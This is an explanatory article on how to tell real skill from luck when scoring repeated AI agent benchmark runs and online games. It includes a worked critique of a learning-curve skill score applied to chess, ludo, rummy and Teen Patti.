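# Separating skill from luck in repeated trials of AI agents

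## Skill, luck and the repeated trial

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. At each step it runs a command or clicks on a web page, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose one agent solves 52 tasks out of 100 and another solves 50. The first may well be better, but it may also have been given tasks that happened to suit it, or have solved two or three that it would fail on another attempt.

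Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and concludes that the second is not reliably better. This holds even if each model would repeat its own answers every time, because the 100 questions are only a sample of what someone could have asked, and another, equally good set could easily reverse the order.

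An agent's *capability* is its expected success rate over a stated population of tasks, under stated conditions. An evaluator can't observe capability directly, only a score on one *task draw*, the set of tasks that ended up in the test out of all those that could have. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, so an agent that tries 100 tasks three times each makes 300 runs. A *seed* is a number that fixes a random process, such as a card shuffle, so that anyone can repeat it exactly.

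Evaluators need to state the population because people can interpret a score in two ways. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and points out that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The narrower measure is sometimes the right one, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory test with published questions, where a candidate needs to know only those questions. Most benchmarks are different, because people use the scores to predict performance outside the benchmark, such as how well a coding agent will do on other code.

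### How big a gap has to be

The *standard error* of a score measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new tasks. For a success rate *p* (tasks solved divided by tasks tried) on *n* tasks, with one run each, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 50% rate on 100 tasks gives √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. A score falls within two standard errors of the agent's capability about 95% of the time, so any score from 40% to 60% is unsurprising for an agent whose capability is exactly 50%.

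The gap between two scores is less certain than either score. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(5² + 5²), about 7.1 points, and the 2-point lead is 0.28 of that. This ratio of an estimated effect to its standard error is the *t-statistic*, and researchers commonly look for a value of about 2 before they rule out chance. Two equally capable agents at 50% would finish two or more tasks apart about 83% of the time. To reach a t-statistic of about 2, the gap would have to be 14 points on 100 tasks, while a 2-point gap would require roughly 4,800 tasks. When both agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task usually lowers those figures. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points without such pairing and 8 with it.

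Real leaderboards now rank agents by gaps of this size. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues for agents to resolve, as of 1 September 2026. The top ten spanned 3.6 points, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points four times in five, but the widest gap between neighbours was 1.4. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points, and the benchmark could separate them into three groups.

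Research on games also uses the t-statistic, but applies it to a *regression slope*. A regression finds the line that best fits a set of points, and the slope is how far the line rises for each step to the right. If players' win rates climb 1 point for every 10 games they have played, the slope is 0.1 points per game. In *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games*, Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024) predicted the April 2024 results of 5,267 strong online chess players from their March results and their ratings. After putting win rates on a transformed scale, they found a slope of 0.1255 on the March results, with a standard error of 0.0138 and therefore a t-statistic of 9.1.

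A t-statistic that high makes chance an unlikely explanation for the link. It is much weaker evidence that the link is strong, because the t-statistic grows with the amount of data. If one agent scores 52% and another 50%, the t-statistic is 0.28 on 100 tasks and 2.8 on 10,000.

### Where luck enters an agent trial

Which tasks happen to be drawn matters even on a benchmark of 500 tasks. On the actual tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the current top ten agents form a single group that the benchmark cannot separate. When Dong and colleagues resampled the tasks at random, the ten split into two groups in 59% of the resamples. Running the agents again on the same tasks does not reduce this variation, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

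A second source of luck is the agent's own output. A language model picks words or word fragments one at a time, partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination on all 500 tasks ten times. Each combination's best and worst scores across its ten identical repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different strategies for solving the task.

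Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes the model always take its likeliest next word, did not remove the variation. One model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues point to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and to the way servers process many requests together. Reusing a seed therefore may not reproduce an agent's run, even though it would reproduce the deal in a card game.

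Researchers in neighbouring fields met this problem earlier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) traces it to deep reinforcement learning, where a 2018 study found that variation between repeated trials made reported improvements hard to interpret. The paper also describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one language model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results.

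How much an agent's results vary between runs depends heavily on the agent and the task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, the model Qwen earned 0.80 of the credit on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding evaluation five times with a model chosen for being middling. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. GPT-6 Astra was far steadier in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran it five times on 50 desktop-computer tasks and changed only the seed. It received identical scores every time on 48 of the 50 tasks.

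The environment around the agent can change too. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and varied only the computing resources. The most generous setup scored 6 points above the strictest, partly because fewer attempts crashed for lack of memory. Ample memory also let the agent succeed with memory-intensive methods that a tight limit rules out, such as installing a full set of statistical software. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they have not measured this effect.

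A memory limit counts as luck only if the evaluator doesn't report it. A published limit is one of the stated conditions in the definition of capability, and an agent can have different capabilities under tight and loose limits. If two developers use different limits and publish neither, readers of the leaderboard see a gap in scores with no explanation. Conditions are harder to specify for tasks on the open web because evaluators don't control the sites. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research, and found that 21.7% of them came from tasks broken by problems such as search engines that had shut down and CAPTCHAs that blocked the agent.

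The grader can also be wrong. The same audit covered five benchmarks and classed 15.3% of the failing verdicts it checked as mistaken, either because the task was broken or because the grader rejected correct work. Graders can pass incorrect work too. OpenAI, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken, because some tests require details that the instructions never mention and others are loose enough to accept incomplete fixes. On SWE-bench Verified itself, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Dong and colleagues found that this share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across 30 agents, so lenient tests inflate some agents' scores more than others'.

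Some graders are language models, which add their own randomness. In one set of trials in *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs, although repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores. A faulty software test, by contrast, tends to make the same mistake each time it checks the same solution, so extra runs will not average the mistake away. Such errors can also be hard to notice. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents a grader that never ran and a cost that software counted twice, both of which looked like ordinary results.

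Maintainers repair these faults, and each repair changes the test. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed nineteen and reset the time, processor and memory limits. They tell users to run their agents again, because old scores measure performance on a different test.

### The skill in a game and the skill of a player

Card and board games posed a similar problem long before AI agents did, and researchers have built several measures of skill from players' records. Most of these measures estimate how much a game such as chess or rummy rewards skill, rather than how good a particular player is. Golf, for example, rewards skill heavily, but chance largely decides which of two equally able golfers wins.

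In the magazine CHANCE, Mike Orkin, a statistician who consults on gambling games, defines a skilled player as one who wins significantly more often than luck would allow, and a skill-based game as one with at least one skilled player. He applied these definitions to a fantasy-sports app with 343,458 contest entries, looking at bets in which a player had to predict two events correctly and would win a quarter of the time by guessing. Of the 1,460 players with at least 20 such bets, 50 won more often than guessing could plausibly explain, even after a correction for the number of players tested. The best had won 197 of 473 bets. The game is therefore skill-based by Orkin's definition, but that doesn't show that any particular player is skilled, since the other 1,410 had records within the range of chance.

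Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, also measure how much a game rewards skill. They give every player an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, and treat a wide spread of ratings as a sign that skill matters. By this measure, poker is mostly luck. Enough repetitions can still reveal the better player. In *Skat and Poker*, Lambrecht told Heidelberg University that after about a hundred games, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent is 75 per cent more likely to have won more of them.

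Someone choosing between the agents that scored 52 and 50 wants to know which is more skilled, which is a question about the players. Most game measures describe the game instead, including the learning-curve skill score of Banerjee and colleagues, a number from 0 to 1 based on how well past wins and experience predict later wins. For benchmarks, a version of the game question is whether the test can tell its entrants apart. SWE-bench Verified could separate the top ten of 2024 but cannot separate the top ten of 2026, even though that group solves more than three-quarters of the tasks.

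### Why researchers studied games

Much of the interest in games came from the law. Many jurisdictions ban or tightly regulate games of chance but not games of skill, so a company's right to operate can depend on how its game is classified. New York prohibits gambling on contests whose outcome "depends in a material degree upon any element of chance", even where skill also plays a part. Orkin objects that every game contains some chance, so a regulator could apply the rule to any of them. Orkin also notes that the statisticians in these disputes usually work for the companies' lawyers, which is a reason for caution when a study finds skill.

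Not every country's law makes this distinction. India's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, which took effect on 1 May 2026, bans online games played for money whether they rest on skill, chance or both. It exempts recognised e-sports.

Online platforms were also attractive for their data. They record every game under the same rules, and the same people come back to play. Banerjee and colleagues obtained about seven weeks of ludo records from one platform, covering 3,033,645 games among 265,062 players. Of these players, 16,197 had at least ten games in each of two months, enough to compare each person's earlier and later records. Agent trials are scarcer and more expensive. The 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified used more than 25 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

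## How the learning-curve skill score is computed

The learning-curve skill score is based on two expectations about games of skill. Players who won often last month should keep winning this month, and players with more practice should do better than those with less. In a game of pure chance, neither past wins nor practice would help predict the next month's results. Tathagata Banerjee, Anushka De, Subhamoy Maitra and Diganta Mukherjee developed the score in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games*, which they posted in October 2024 and revised in 2025.

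The score is used to compare four games. In rummy, players draw and discard cards until they can arrange a hand of 13 into sequences and sets. The shuffle introduces chance, and each player's cards are hidden from the other. Ludo is a race around a board in which a die limits the moves available each turn, but both players can see the whole position. Teen Patti is a three-card betting game, popular in India, that most people regard as largely luck. Chess is the benchmark for skill because its only element of chance is who plays White.

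### The regression

Banerjee and colleagues begin with a model of what produces a win. A player has some innate skill, which nobody can observe, and adds to it by learning from experience. Skill guides the player's choice of strategy, and the result depends on both players' strategies and on luck. Innate skill stays the same from one month to the next, so subtracting a player's earlier results from the later ones should cancel it and leave the effect of learning. From this reasoning they arrive at a regression that predicts each player's win rate in the second half of the record:

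Φ⁻¹(*w*₂) = α₀ + α₁Φ⁻¹(*w*₁) + β₁*e*₁ + β₂*e*₂ + error

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the player's win rates in the two halves, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ measure experience in each half. The regression estimates the four Greek-letter coefficients from the data, including α₁, which measures how much of a player's earlier success carries over. A strict subtraction would instead fix α₁ at 1.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A win rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 84% becomes about 1, and rates below 50% become negative. Win rates are converted because a straight line fitted to them directly could go below 0% or above 100%.

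The experience measures come from *m*₀, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the numbers of games a player has completed by the start, midpoint and end of the record. First-half experience is (*m*₀ + *m*₁)/2, the average of the counts at the start and the midpoint. Second-half experience is (*m*₂ − *m*₁)/2, half the number of games played after the midpoint. A player with 100 games at the start, 140 at the midpoint and 200 at the end has a first-half experience of 120 and a second-half experience of 30.

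The coefficient α₁ measures *persistence*, the tendency of those who did well in one set of trials to do well in the next. In ludo it is 0.2823. Suppose two ludo players have equal experience, but one won 60% of first-half games and the other won 50%. The regression predicts that this gap will shrink from 10 points to just under 3 in the second half. In rummy, where the coefficient is 0.1092, it would shrink to about 1 point. Banerjee and colleagues interpret persistence as innate skill, although it also reflects anything players learned before the records began or on other sites.

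The coefficient β₁ on first-half experience is meant to capture learning. If it is positive, players who had played more games in the first half went on to win more often than others with the same first-half win rate. The coefficient β₂ on second-half experience is harder to interpret, because playing more games in that half gives a player more chances to learn but can also be tiring. In a ludo experiment with 12 players, those who played more second-half games tended to win less, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

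Banerjee and colleagues measure experience in chess by a player's ratings, but in the other games by the number of games played. For their main chess data, first-half experience is the average of a player's ratings after the first and last games in March 2024. Second-half experience is the average of the equivalent April ratings, minus the rating at the end of March. They then rescale both measures to run from 0 to 10. A rating summarises how well someone has played, so a new player who wins a lot can have a higher rating than a veteran who loses a lot. The website also updates ratings after every game, so April's results affect both the win rate being predicted and one of the measures used to predict it.

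### From t-statistics to a score

The regression coefficients are in different units for different games. The coefficient on first-half experience is 0.00000081 in rummy, where it is based on a count of games, and 0.206 in chess, where it is based on a rescaled rating. Banerjee and colleagues therefore discard the coefficients and keep their t-statistics, which have no units.

They label the t-statistics *t*₁ for the first-half win rate, *t*₂ for first-half experience and *t*₃ for second-half experience. They then convert each *t* into a value *x* between 0 and 1:

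| t-statistic | Value of *x* |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | *t*/4 |
| Above 2, up to 5 | (*t* + 1)/6 |
| Above 5 | 1 |

A t-statistic of 0 or below earns 0, a t-statistic of 2 earns 0.5, and a t-statistic of 5 or above earns the full 1. Credit rises faster between 0 and 2 than between 2 and 5. A game in which experienced players win significantly less often gets the same zero for learning as a game in which experience makes no difference.

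The score is a weighted average of the three values:

*s* = (2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + *x*₃)/7

The score gives first-half experience a weight of 4/7, first-half win rate 2/7, and second-half experience 1/7. A game with strong persistence but no link between experience and winning would score 2/7, or about 0.29.

Rummy is a good game to work through, because its three t-statistics fall in three different rows of the table:

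- The first-half win rate has a t-statistic of 15.738. That is above 5, so *x*₁ = 1.
- First-half experience has a t-statistic of 2.149. That is between 2 and 5, so *x*₂ = (2.149 + 1)/6 = 0.525.
- Second-half experience has a t-statistic of 1.065. That is below 2, so *x*₃ = 1.065/4 = 0.266.

The score is then (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.525 + 0.266)/7 = 4.366/7 = 0.62. Past wins contribute 0.29 of that total, first-half experience 0.30 and second-half experience 0.04.

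In their step-by-step summary, Banerjee and colleagues describe normalising the regression slope, but they computed their published scores from the t-statistics. The two procedures can give quite different answers because only the t-statistic grows with the amount of data. Anyone reproducing the method should therefore work from the published t-statistics.

### Results for the four games

The chess data come from Lichess, an online chess site. They cover games of blitz, a fast form of chess, between players rated 2300 or higher who played at least five games in both March and April 2024. For ludo, Banerjee and colleagues used the platform records described earlier. The rummy data cover 20,000 people who played the two-player game online. The Teen Patti data come from five-player tables of the "No Limit" version.

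The table gives the t-statistics, the resulting scores, and R², the share of the variation in second-half results that the regression accounts for.

| Game | Players | R² | *t*₁, first-half win rate | *t*₂, first-half experience | *t*₃, second-half experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5,267 | 0.574 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 1.00 |
| Ludo | 16,197 | 0.136 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 18.9 | 0.64 |
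| Rummy | 20,000 | 0.013 | 15.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| Teen Patti | 53,621 | 0.116 | 82.0 | −9.7 | 9.9 | 0.43 |

All four games reach the maximum for persistence, so their scores differ only because of the two experience terms. Chess also reaches the maximum on both of those. Teen Patti gets zero for first-half experience, because players with more of it won less often, and so loses four-sevenths of the available score. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that Teen Patti involves some innate skill, perhaps in bluffing or reading opponents, but no strategic learning.

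Ludo's t-statistic for first-half experience is 1.459, below the usual threshold of 2. The formula still gives partial credit for this, which accounts for 0.21 of ludo's score of 0.64. Without credit for t-statistics below 2, ludo would score 0.43, the same as Teen Patti.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its table of scores lists Teen Patti's t-statistic for past wins as 93.7, but the regression gives 82.0, and a summary table lists the R² as 0.15 instead of 0.116. Neither discrepancy affects the score, since any t-statistic above 5 counts as 1. Banerjee and colleagues also analysed the "Regular" version of Teen Patti, with 38,927 players, but did not publish a score for it. Its t-statistics of 38.1, −1.2 and 1.5 would give a score of 0.34.

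A more important mismatch is in the data behind the scores. Banerjee and colleagues introduce the scores by referring to two smaller regressions, one on the 12-player ludo experiment and one on 96 people who played in both the 2022 and 2023 editions of a rapid-chess tournament. But the t-statistics in their table of scores come from the large online datasets. The smaller regressions would give scores of 0.55 for ludo and 0.78 for chess, which would put ludo below rummy.

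Banerjee and colleagues also ran the regression on classical chess, with only ten players who had competed in successive years, and found no significant predictors. Those t-statistics would give chess a score of 0.23, compared with 0.78 in the dataset of 96 players and 1.00 in the dataset of 5,267, although the three datasets also differ in game format. The researchers call the classical results unreliable because there were so few players, and they treat the smaller datasets as illustrations.

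### Ludo or rummy?

Before calculating any scores, Banerjee and colleagues had ranked the games by which predictors were significant and in which direction. Their order, from least to most skill, was Teen Patti, ludo, rummy and chess. The scores reverse the middle two, with ludo at 0.64 and rummy at 0.62. To check whether such a small gap is meaningful, the researchers used a *bootstrap*, a way of estimating how much a result would vary with a different sample. For each game, they drew players at random from the original data, allowing repeats, until they had a sample of the same size, and then calculated the score. They did this 10,000 times per game.

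They also varied the formula, which gives a t-statistic half credit at a lower cut-off *a* and full credit at an upper cut-off *b*. The published scores use cut-offs of 2 and 5, and the alternatives moved each one up or down by half a unit. Combining five pairs of cut-offs with four sets of weights produced 20 distributions of scores for each game.

Chess scored 1 in all of them. With the original cut-offs and the weights closest to the published ones, the other results were:

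| Game | Median score | Range of the middle 80% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ludo | 0.620 | 0.430 to 0.802 |
| Rummy | 0.621 | 0.517 to 0.694 |
| Teen Patti | 0.430 | 0.317 to 0.430 |

The medians for ludo and rummy differ by a thousandth, and their ranges overlap almost completely. Ludo has the higher median in 14 of the 20 combinations and rummy in the other 6. The order depends mainly on the weight given to second-half experience. Ludo has the maximum score on that term and rummy has a very low one, so rummy has the higher median in all five combinations that give the term its smallest weight, 0.1. Banerjee and colleagues accept that the order is unsettled and conclude that the two games involve similar amounts of skill, though perhaps of different kinds.

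They are more confident that Teen Patti ranks below both, and describe the ranges as "practically separated". But the bottom of ludo's range equals the top of Teen Patti's in all 20 combinations, because ludo's link between first-half experience and winning falls to zero or below in at least a tenth of the resamples. In those resamples, ludo gets no credit for learning and scores the same as Teen Patti. Rummy's range stays above Teen Patti's under most settings, but overlaps with it under some of the stricter cut-offs.

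### The authors' case for their choices

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that several parts of the formula are matters of judgement. They give three reasons for counting learning twice as heavily as past wins. First, they consider improvement with repeated play more convincing evidence of skill than a high win rate early in the record, which could come from luck or from practice that the data don't include. Second, they see skill as something that people develop through practice. Third, courts and regulators are more likely to accept a game as one of skill if success depends on effort and experience. Second-half experience gets the smallest weight because it may mix learning with fatigue.

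The legal argument explains why the weighting is useful in a dispute over gambling law, but it does not show that the weighting measures skill more accurately. The robustness tests don't show this either, because every set of weights tested gives learning about twice the weight of past wins. If the formula reversed that ratio, Teen Patti's score would rise from 0.43 to 0.71, close behind rummy at 0.76.

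Banerjee and colleagues relate the cut-offs to statistical significance. They put the probability that chance alone would produce a t-statistic of 2 at about one in a hundred, and a t-statistic of 5 at about one in a million. These are round figures, and the usual two-sided test gives about 1 in 22 and 1 in 1.7 million. They call the cut-offs subjective and open to revision. They argue that this flexibility is deliberate, because a regulator and a game designer may care about different aspects of skill, and that the framework should supply a range of values for debate instead of one correct number.

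Banerjee and colleagues also defend the low R² values. In rummy, past wins and experience together account for only 1.3% of the variation in players' later results, and the predictions typically miss by about 9 percentage points for a player who wins half the time. They argue that human behaviour is noisy, and that a player's mood, device and the time of day can all affect a game but aren't in the data. They note that behavioural researchers accept R² values as low as 0.01 to 0.05 when the effects are statistically and practically significant. With large samples, they consider the significance of each coefficient more informative than R².

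This is a fair defence of the claim that a link exists. A regression can detect a real effect of experience even when most of the variation comes from elsewhere, and some of the scatter is luck from a limited number of games. But practical significance needs separate evidence, and with an R² of 0.013, the rummy regression is of very little use for predicting how any one player will do next.

### Who supplied the data

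In the revised paper, Banerjee and colleagues name the Indian company Games24x7 as a source of data. According to the World Economic Forum, the company's products include the rummy site RummyCircle and the fantasy-sports platform My11Circle. The ludo records come from My11Circle, which introduced its ludo game mainly to collect data on how people play.

The first version of the paper thanks Tridib Mukherjee for comments and suggestions. Gupta's *Games24x7 elevates Tridib Mukherjee to Chief Data Science and AI officer* reported his promotion in May 2024, five months before the paper appeared. Mukherjee later worked with two of the score's authors on a different approach to rummy, *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues, 2025), which rated individual simulated players and adjusted for the quality of their opening hands.

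Games24x7 had a commercial interest in the answer. *All in*, a column by Khanna for the legal news site Bar and Bench, describes how India's online gaming companies staked their business on the argument that games of skill are not gambling. On 27 May 2026, the country's Supreme Court rejected that argument for games played for money. The company's interest makes independent checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. Its records are proprietary, whereas Lichess publishes its games, so outside researchers can repeat the chess analysis much more easily than the ludo and rummy ones.

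## What moves the score besides skill

We can test the score without the companies' records. The published t-statistics are enough to work out how it would change with more or fewer players, and we can also try it on a game of coin tosses, where we already know the right answer.

### The same game with more players

The score is built from t-statistics, which grow with the square root of the number of players. Rummy's t-statistics of 15.7, 2.1 and 1.1 come from 20,000 players. With 2,000 players, each would be about √10, or 3.16, times smaller, and the score would fall from 0.62 to 0.39. With 200,000 players the score would rise to 0.96, and with about 440,000 it would reach 1.00, level with chess. Similarly, the Lichess chess results would give a score of only about 0.50 if they came from 96 players. In each case the rules and the players' ability stay the same, so the score partly measures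 how strong the evidence is that skill exists, as well as how much skill there is.

This matters for the ranking because the four datasets differ in size. If every dataset had 5,267 players, as the chess dataset does, ludo would score 0.55, rummy 0.46 and Teen Patti 0.38, so ludo and rummy would no longer be nearly tied. The bootstrap could not reveal the problem, because every resample had as many players as the original data.

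Banerjee and colleagues prefer a predictor's statistical significance to R². Significance is enough for a court that wants to know only whether a game involves any skill, but comparing games requires a measure of how much skill each involves. One such measure, the *partial correlation*, can be calculated from the published figures. It shows how closely one predictor tracks later win rates when the others stay fixed, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals *t*/√(*t*² + *d*), where *t* is the predictor's t-statistic and *d* is the number of players minus four, the number of coefficients in the regression. Adding players makes the estimate more precise but does not in itself increase it.

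| Game | First-half win rate | First-half experience | Second-half experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Ludo | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Rummy | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Teen Patti | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

First-half experience is a far stronger predictor in chess than in the other games, and its links in ludo and rummy are close to zero. In rummy, it explains about 0.02% of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained, yet it supplies almost half of the game's score. Teen Patti has the strongest persistence of the four games, but this doesn't show in the score because every game gets full marks for persistence. The chess figure for past wins probably understates persistence, because a player's rating already reflects earlier wins.

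### A game of coin tosses

If players toss fair coins and nobody's results affect how long they play, neither past wins nor experience can predict later wins. Each t-statistic is then about as likely to be negative as positive, and averages zero. But the score counts negative values as zero and gives credit for positive ones, so its average is above zero by chance alone.

When there is no effect, t-statistics roughly follow a bell curve. Values between 0 and 2 then contribute 0.086 to the average credit, and the rare values above 2 add 0.013, for a total of about 0.10. The score is a weighted average of three such credits, so its expected value is also about 0.10, however many players there are. If the three t-statistics are independent, individual scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The score of 0.23 for classical chess, from ten players, is therefore not clearly above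 what chance could produce. A frozen agent, which carries nothing over from one run to the next, would also get some credit for learning by chance.

A baseline of 0.10 is too low to explain the main scores of any of the four games. Researchers can also measure the baseline for a particular dataset by simulating coin-tossers who play as many games as the real players did, then running the same regression on them. They could instead count negative t-statistics against a game, which would lower the expected score for coin tosses to zero. But Teen Patti would then score −0.14, and it is hard to say what a negative amount of skill would mean.

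### Players who stop after losing

The coin-tossers' records are more misleading if their results affect when they stop. Suppose each player stops at the first loss. A player who has tossed *n* times has won all but the last toss, so the win rate is (*n* − 1)/*n*. Players with two tosses have won 50%, those with five 80% and those with ten 90%. A chart of win rate against experience looks like a learning curve, even though half of all the tosses win. If players instead stopped at their first win, the win rate would be 1/*n*, and they would seem to get worse with experience.

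This fault mainly affects the skill score's second-half experience term. In a game of pure chance, a player's first month can't predict the second, but within the second month a lucky run produces both more wins and more games. With enough players, the term would get full credit and raise the game's expected score from 0.10 to about 0.23.

The published ludo results fit this pattern, with a t-statistic of 18.9 for second-half experience and only 1.5 for first-half experience. In Teen Patti, the coefficient is −5.7 for first-half experience and +5.9 for second-half experience, so the two almost cancel for a player with more of both. Coefficients like these often appear when two predictors are strongly correlated, as they would be if people who play a lot in one half also play a lot in the other. The regression then mostly compares players who increased their play with players who cut back.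 Those who increased their play won more, perhaps because they were learning, but perhaps because people keep playing while they are winning. Teen Patti's zero for learning, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking, depends on that negative coefficient.

Real players do stop in response to their results. Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, studied more than 3 million plays of Axon, an online game. Players were especially likely to stop after beating their previous score by 10,000 to 15,000 points, so the last game of a session had an unusually high score on average. This had affected an earlier study of the same data, which found that people who spread their first ten games over more than a day scored higher, and attributed this to rest. Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that these people must have had at least two sessions, and therefore more of the high-scoring last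 games. Part of the difference came from when people stopped, although breaks between sessions still helped when the researchers left out the last game.

Agarwal and colleagues checked for learning by shuffling the order of the games within each session, and the upward trend disappeared. The order therefore matters, but shuffling would also remove a trend caused by quitting. Their better evidence for learning is that scores rose during sessions even before the final game.

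A cleaner correction is to predict each game from what happened before it. Half of all the coin-tossers who make a tenth toss win it, so the false learning curve disappears. Experimenters who control the trial can also set the number of games in advance.

Neither way of counting is enough if weaker players leave and stronger ones stay, because the average then rises even if no one improves. Steyvers and Benjamin (2019), in *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions*, found this kind of dropout on the brain-training site Lumosity, especially among older users. In a memory game, users in their fifties who quit after 15 to 25 plays averaged 38.4 correct answers in their first three plays, compared with 42.5 for those who played at least 60 times. By plays 13 to 15, the gap had grown from 4 answers to 7. Steyvers and Benjamin argue that correcting for this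 dropout requires a model of why people stay or leave. They could not tell whether poor progress made people quit or people who were about to quit stopped trying.

### Evenly matched opponents

Matchmaking can hide real skill. If a chess player improves by 200 Elo points, their expected score against the same opponents rises from 50% to about 76%. But many platforms pair people with similar ratings, so the player soon meets stronger opponents and goes back to winning about half the time. With perfect matching, the results of even a game of pure skill would resemble coin tosses in the regression, and the game's expected score would be about 0.10.

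In *Individual performance in team-based online games*, Sapienza, Zeng and colleagues (2018) examined about 242,000 matches of the team game League of Legends, involving 16,665 active players, and found a correlation of just 0.02 between experience and winning. They suggest that the game's Elo-like matching is responsible. The players may also not have improved, since a measure of individual play based on kills, assists and deaths stayed flat, but that measure also depends on the opposition. Stafford and Vaci (2022), in *Maximizing the potential of digital games for understanding skill acquisition*, describe another study of the game, with 313,184 players, in which the learning rate over ten early games predicted performance a year later. That result would be surprising if experience made no difference.

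The usual fix is to replace win rates with ratings that account for the opponent. *Faithfulness-boost effect* (Landfried, Fernández Slezak and Mocskos, 2019) did this for Conquer Club, an online game based on Risk. It used TrueSkill, a rating system that works like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Between two players, a four-point lead raises the stronger player's chance of winning from 50% to two-thirds. Ratings rose steadily with experience, and players who completed at least 64 games followed almost the same curve regardless of how many more they played.

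Elo and TrueSkill ratings can mislead about change over time. They use only past results, so a player's first ratings are unreliable, and ratings from different years may not be comparable. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) provides software that also uses later games to revise earlier estimates. Even this software cannot detect an improvement that all players share, because game results show only how players compare with one another. Detecting it would require an opponent that never changes, such as a fixed computer program.

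Banerjee and colleagues use ratings to measure experience in chess, so the skill score for chess partly avoids the problem. But they still predict a win rate, and their formula has no term for the strength of the opposition in any of the four games.

### Too few games per player

A win rate from a handful of games is mostly luck. Suppose that players' true win rates never change and have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The fewer games each person plays in each half, the more luck affects their results, and the less persistence a regression will show.

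| Games per half | Typical error in a win rate | Slope on first-half wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 0.09 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.91 |

Skill is the same in all three rows. With 100 players and ten games per half, the t-statistic for past wins would typically be about 0.9, which gives a credit of 0.23. With 100 games per half, it would be about 5.7, which gives full credit. Ludo's larger persistence coefficient (0.28, compared with 0.11 for rummy) could therefore reflect longer records instead of more skill.

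Short records also produce extreme results. The chess data include players with as few as five games in a month. Someone tossing a coin would win or lose all five one time in 16. The inverse normal function has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so analysts must adjust or drop such records, and either choice can affect the coefficients.

Noise can create false evidence of learning as well as hide persistence, so a link that shows up despite the noise isn't necessarily real. The regression uses first-half wins to account for players' existing skill. If those wins measure skill poorly, some of it remains unaccounted for, and when better players also play more, their extra experience appears to explain their later success.

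*Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a formula for how much of a false link remains. With symbols suited to this case, the partial correlation between experience and later wins is:

(*r*₁ − *λr*₂*r*₃)/√((1 − *λr*₂²)(1 − *λr*₃²))

*r*₁ is the plain correlation between experience and later wins, *r*₂ is the correlation between experience and true skill, and *r*₃ is the correlation between later wins and true skill. The *reliability λ* is the share of the variation in first-half win rates that comes from skill. If *λ* is 1, the formula gives zero when experience has no effect of its own.

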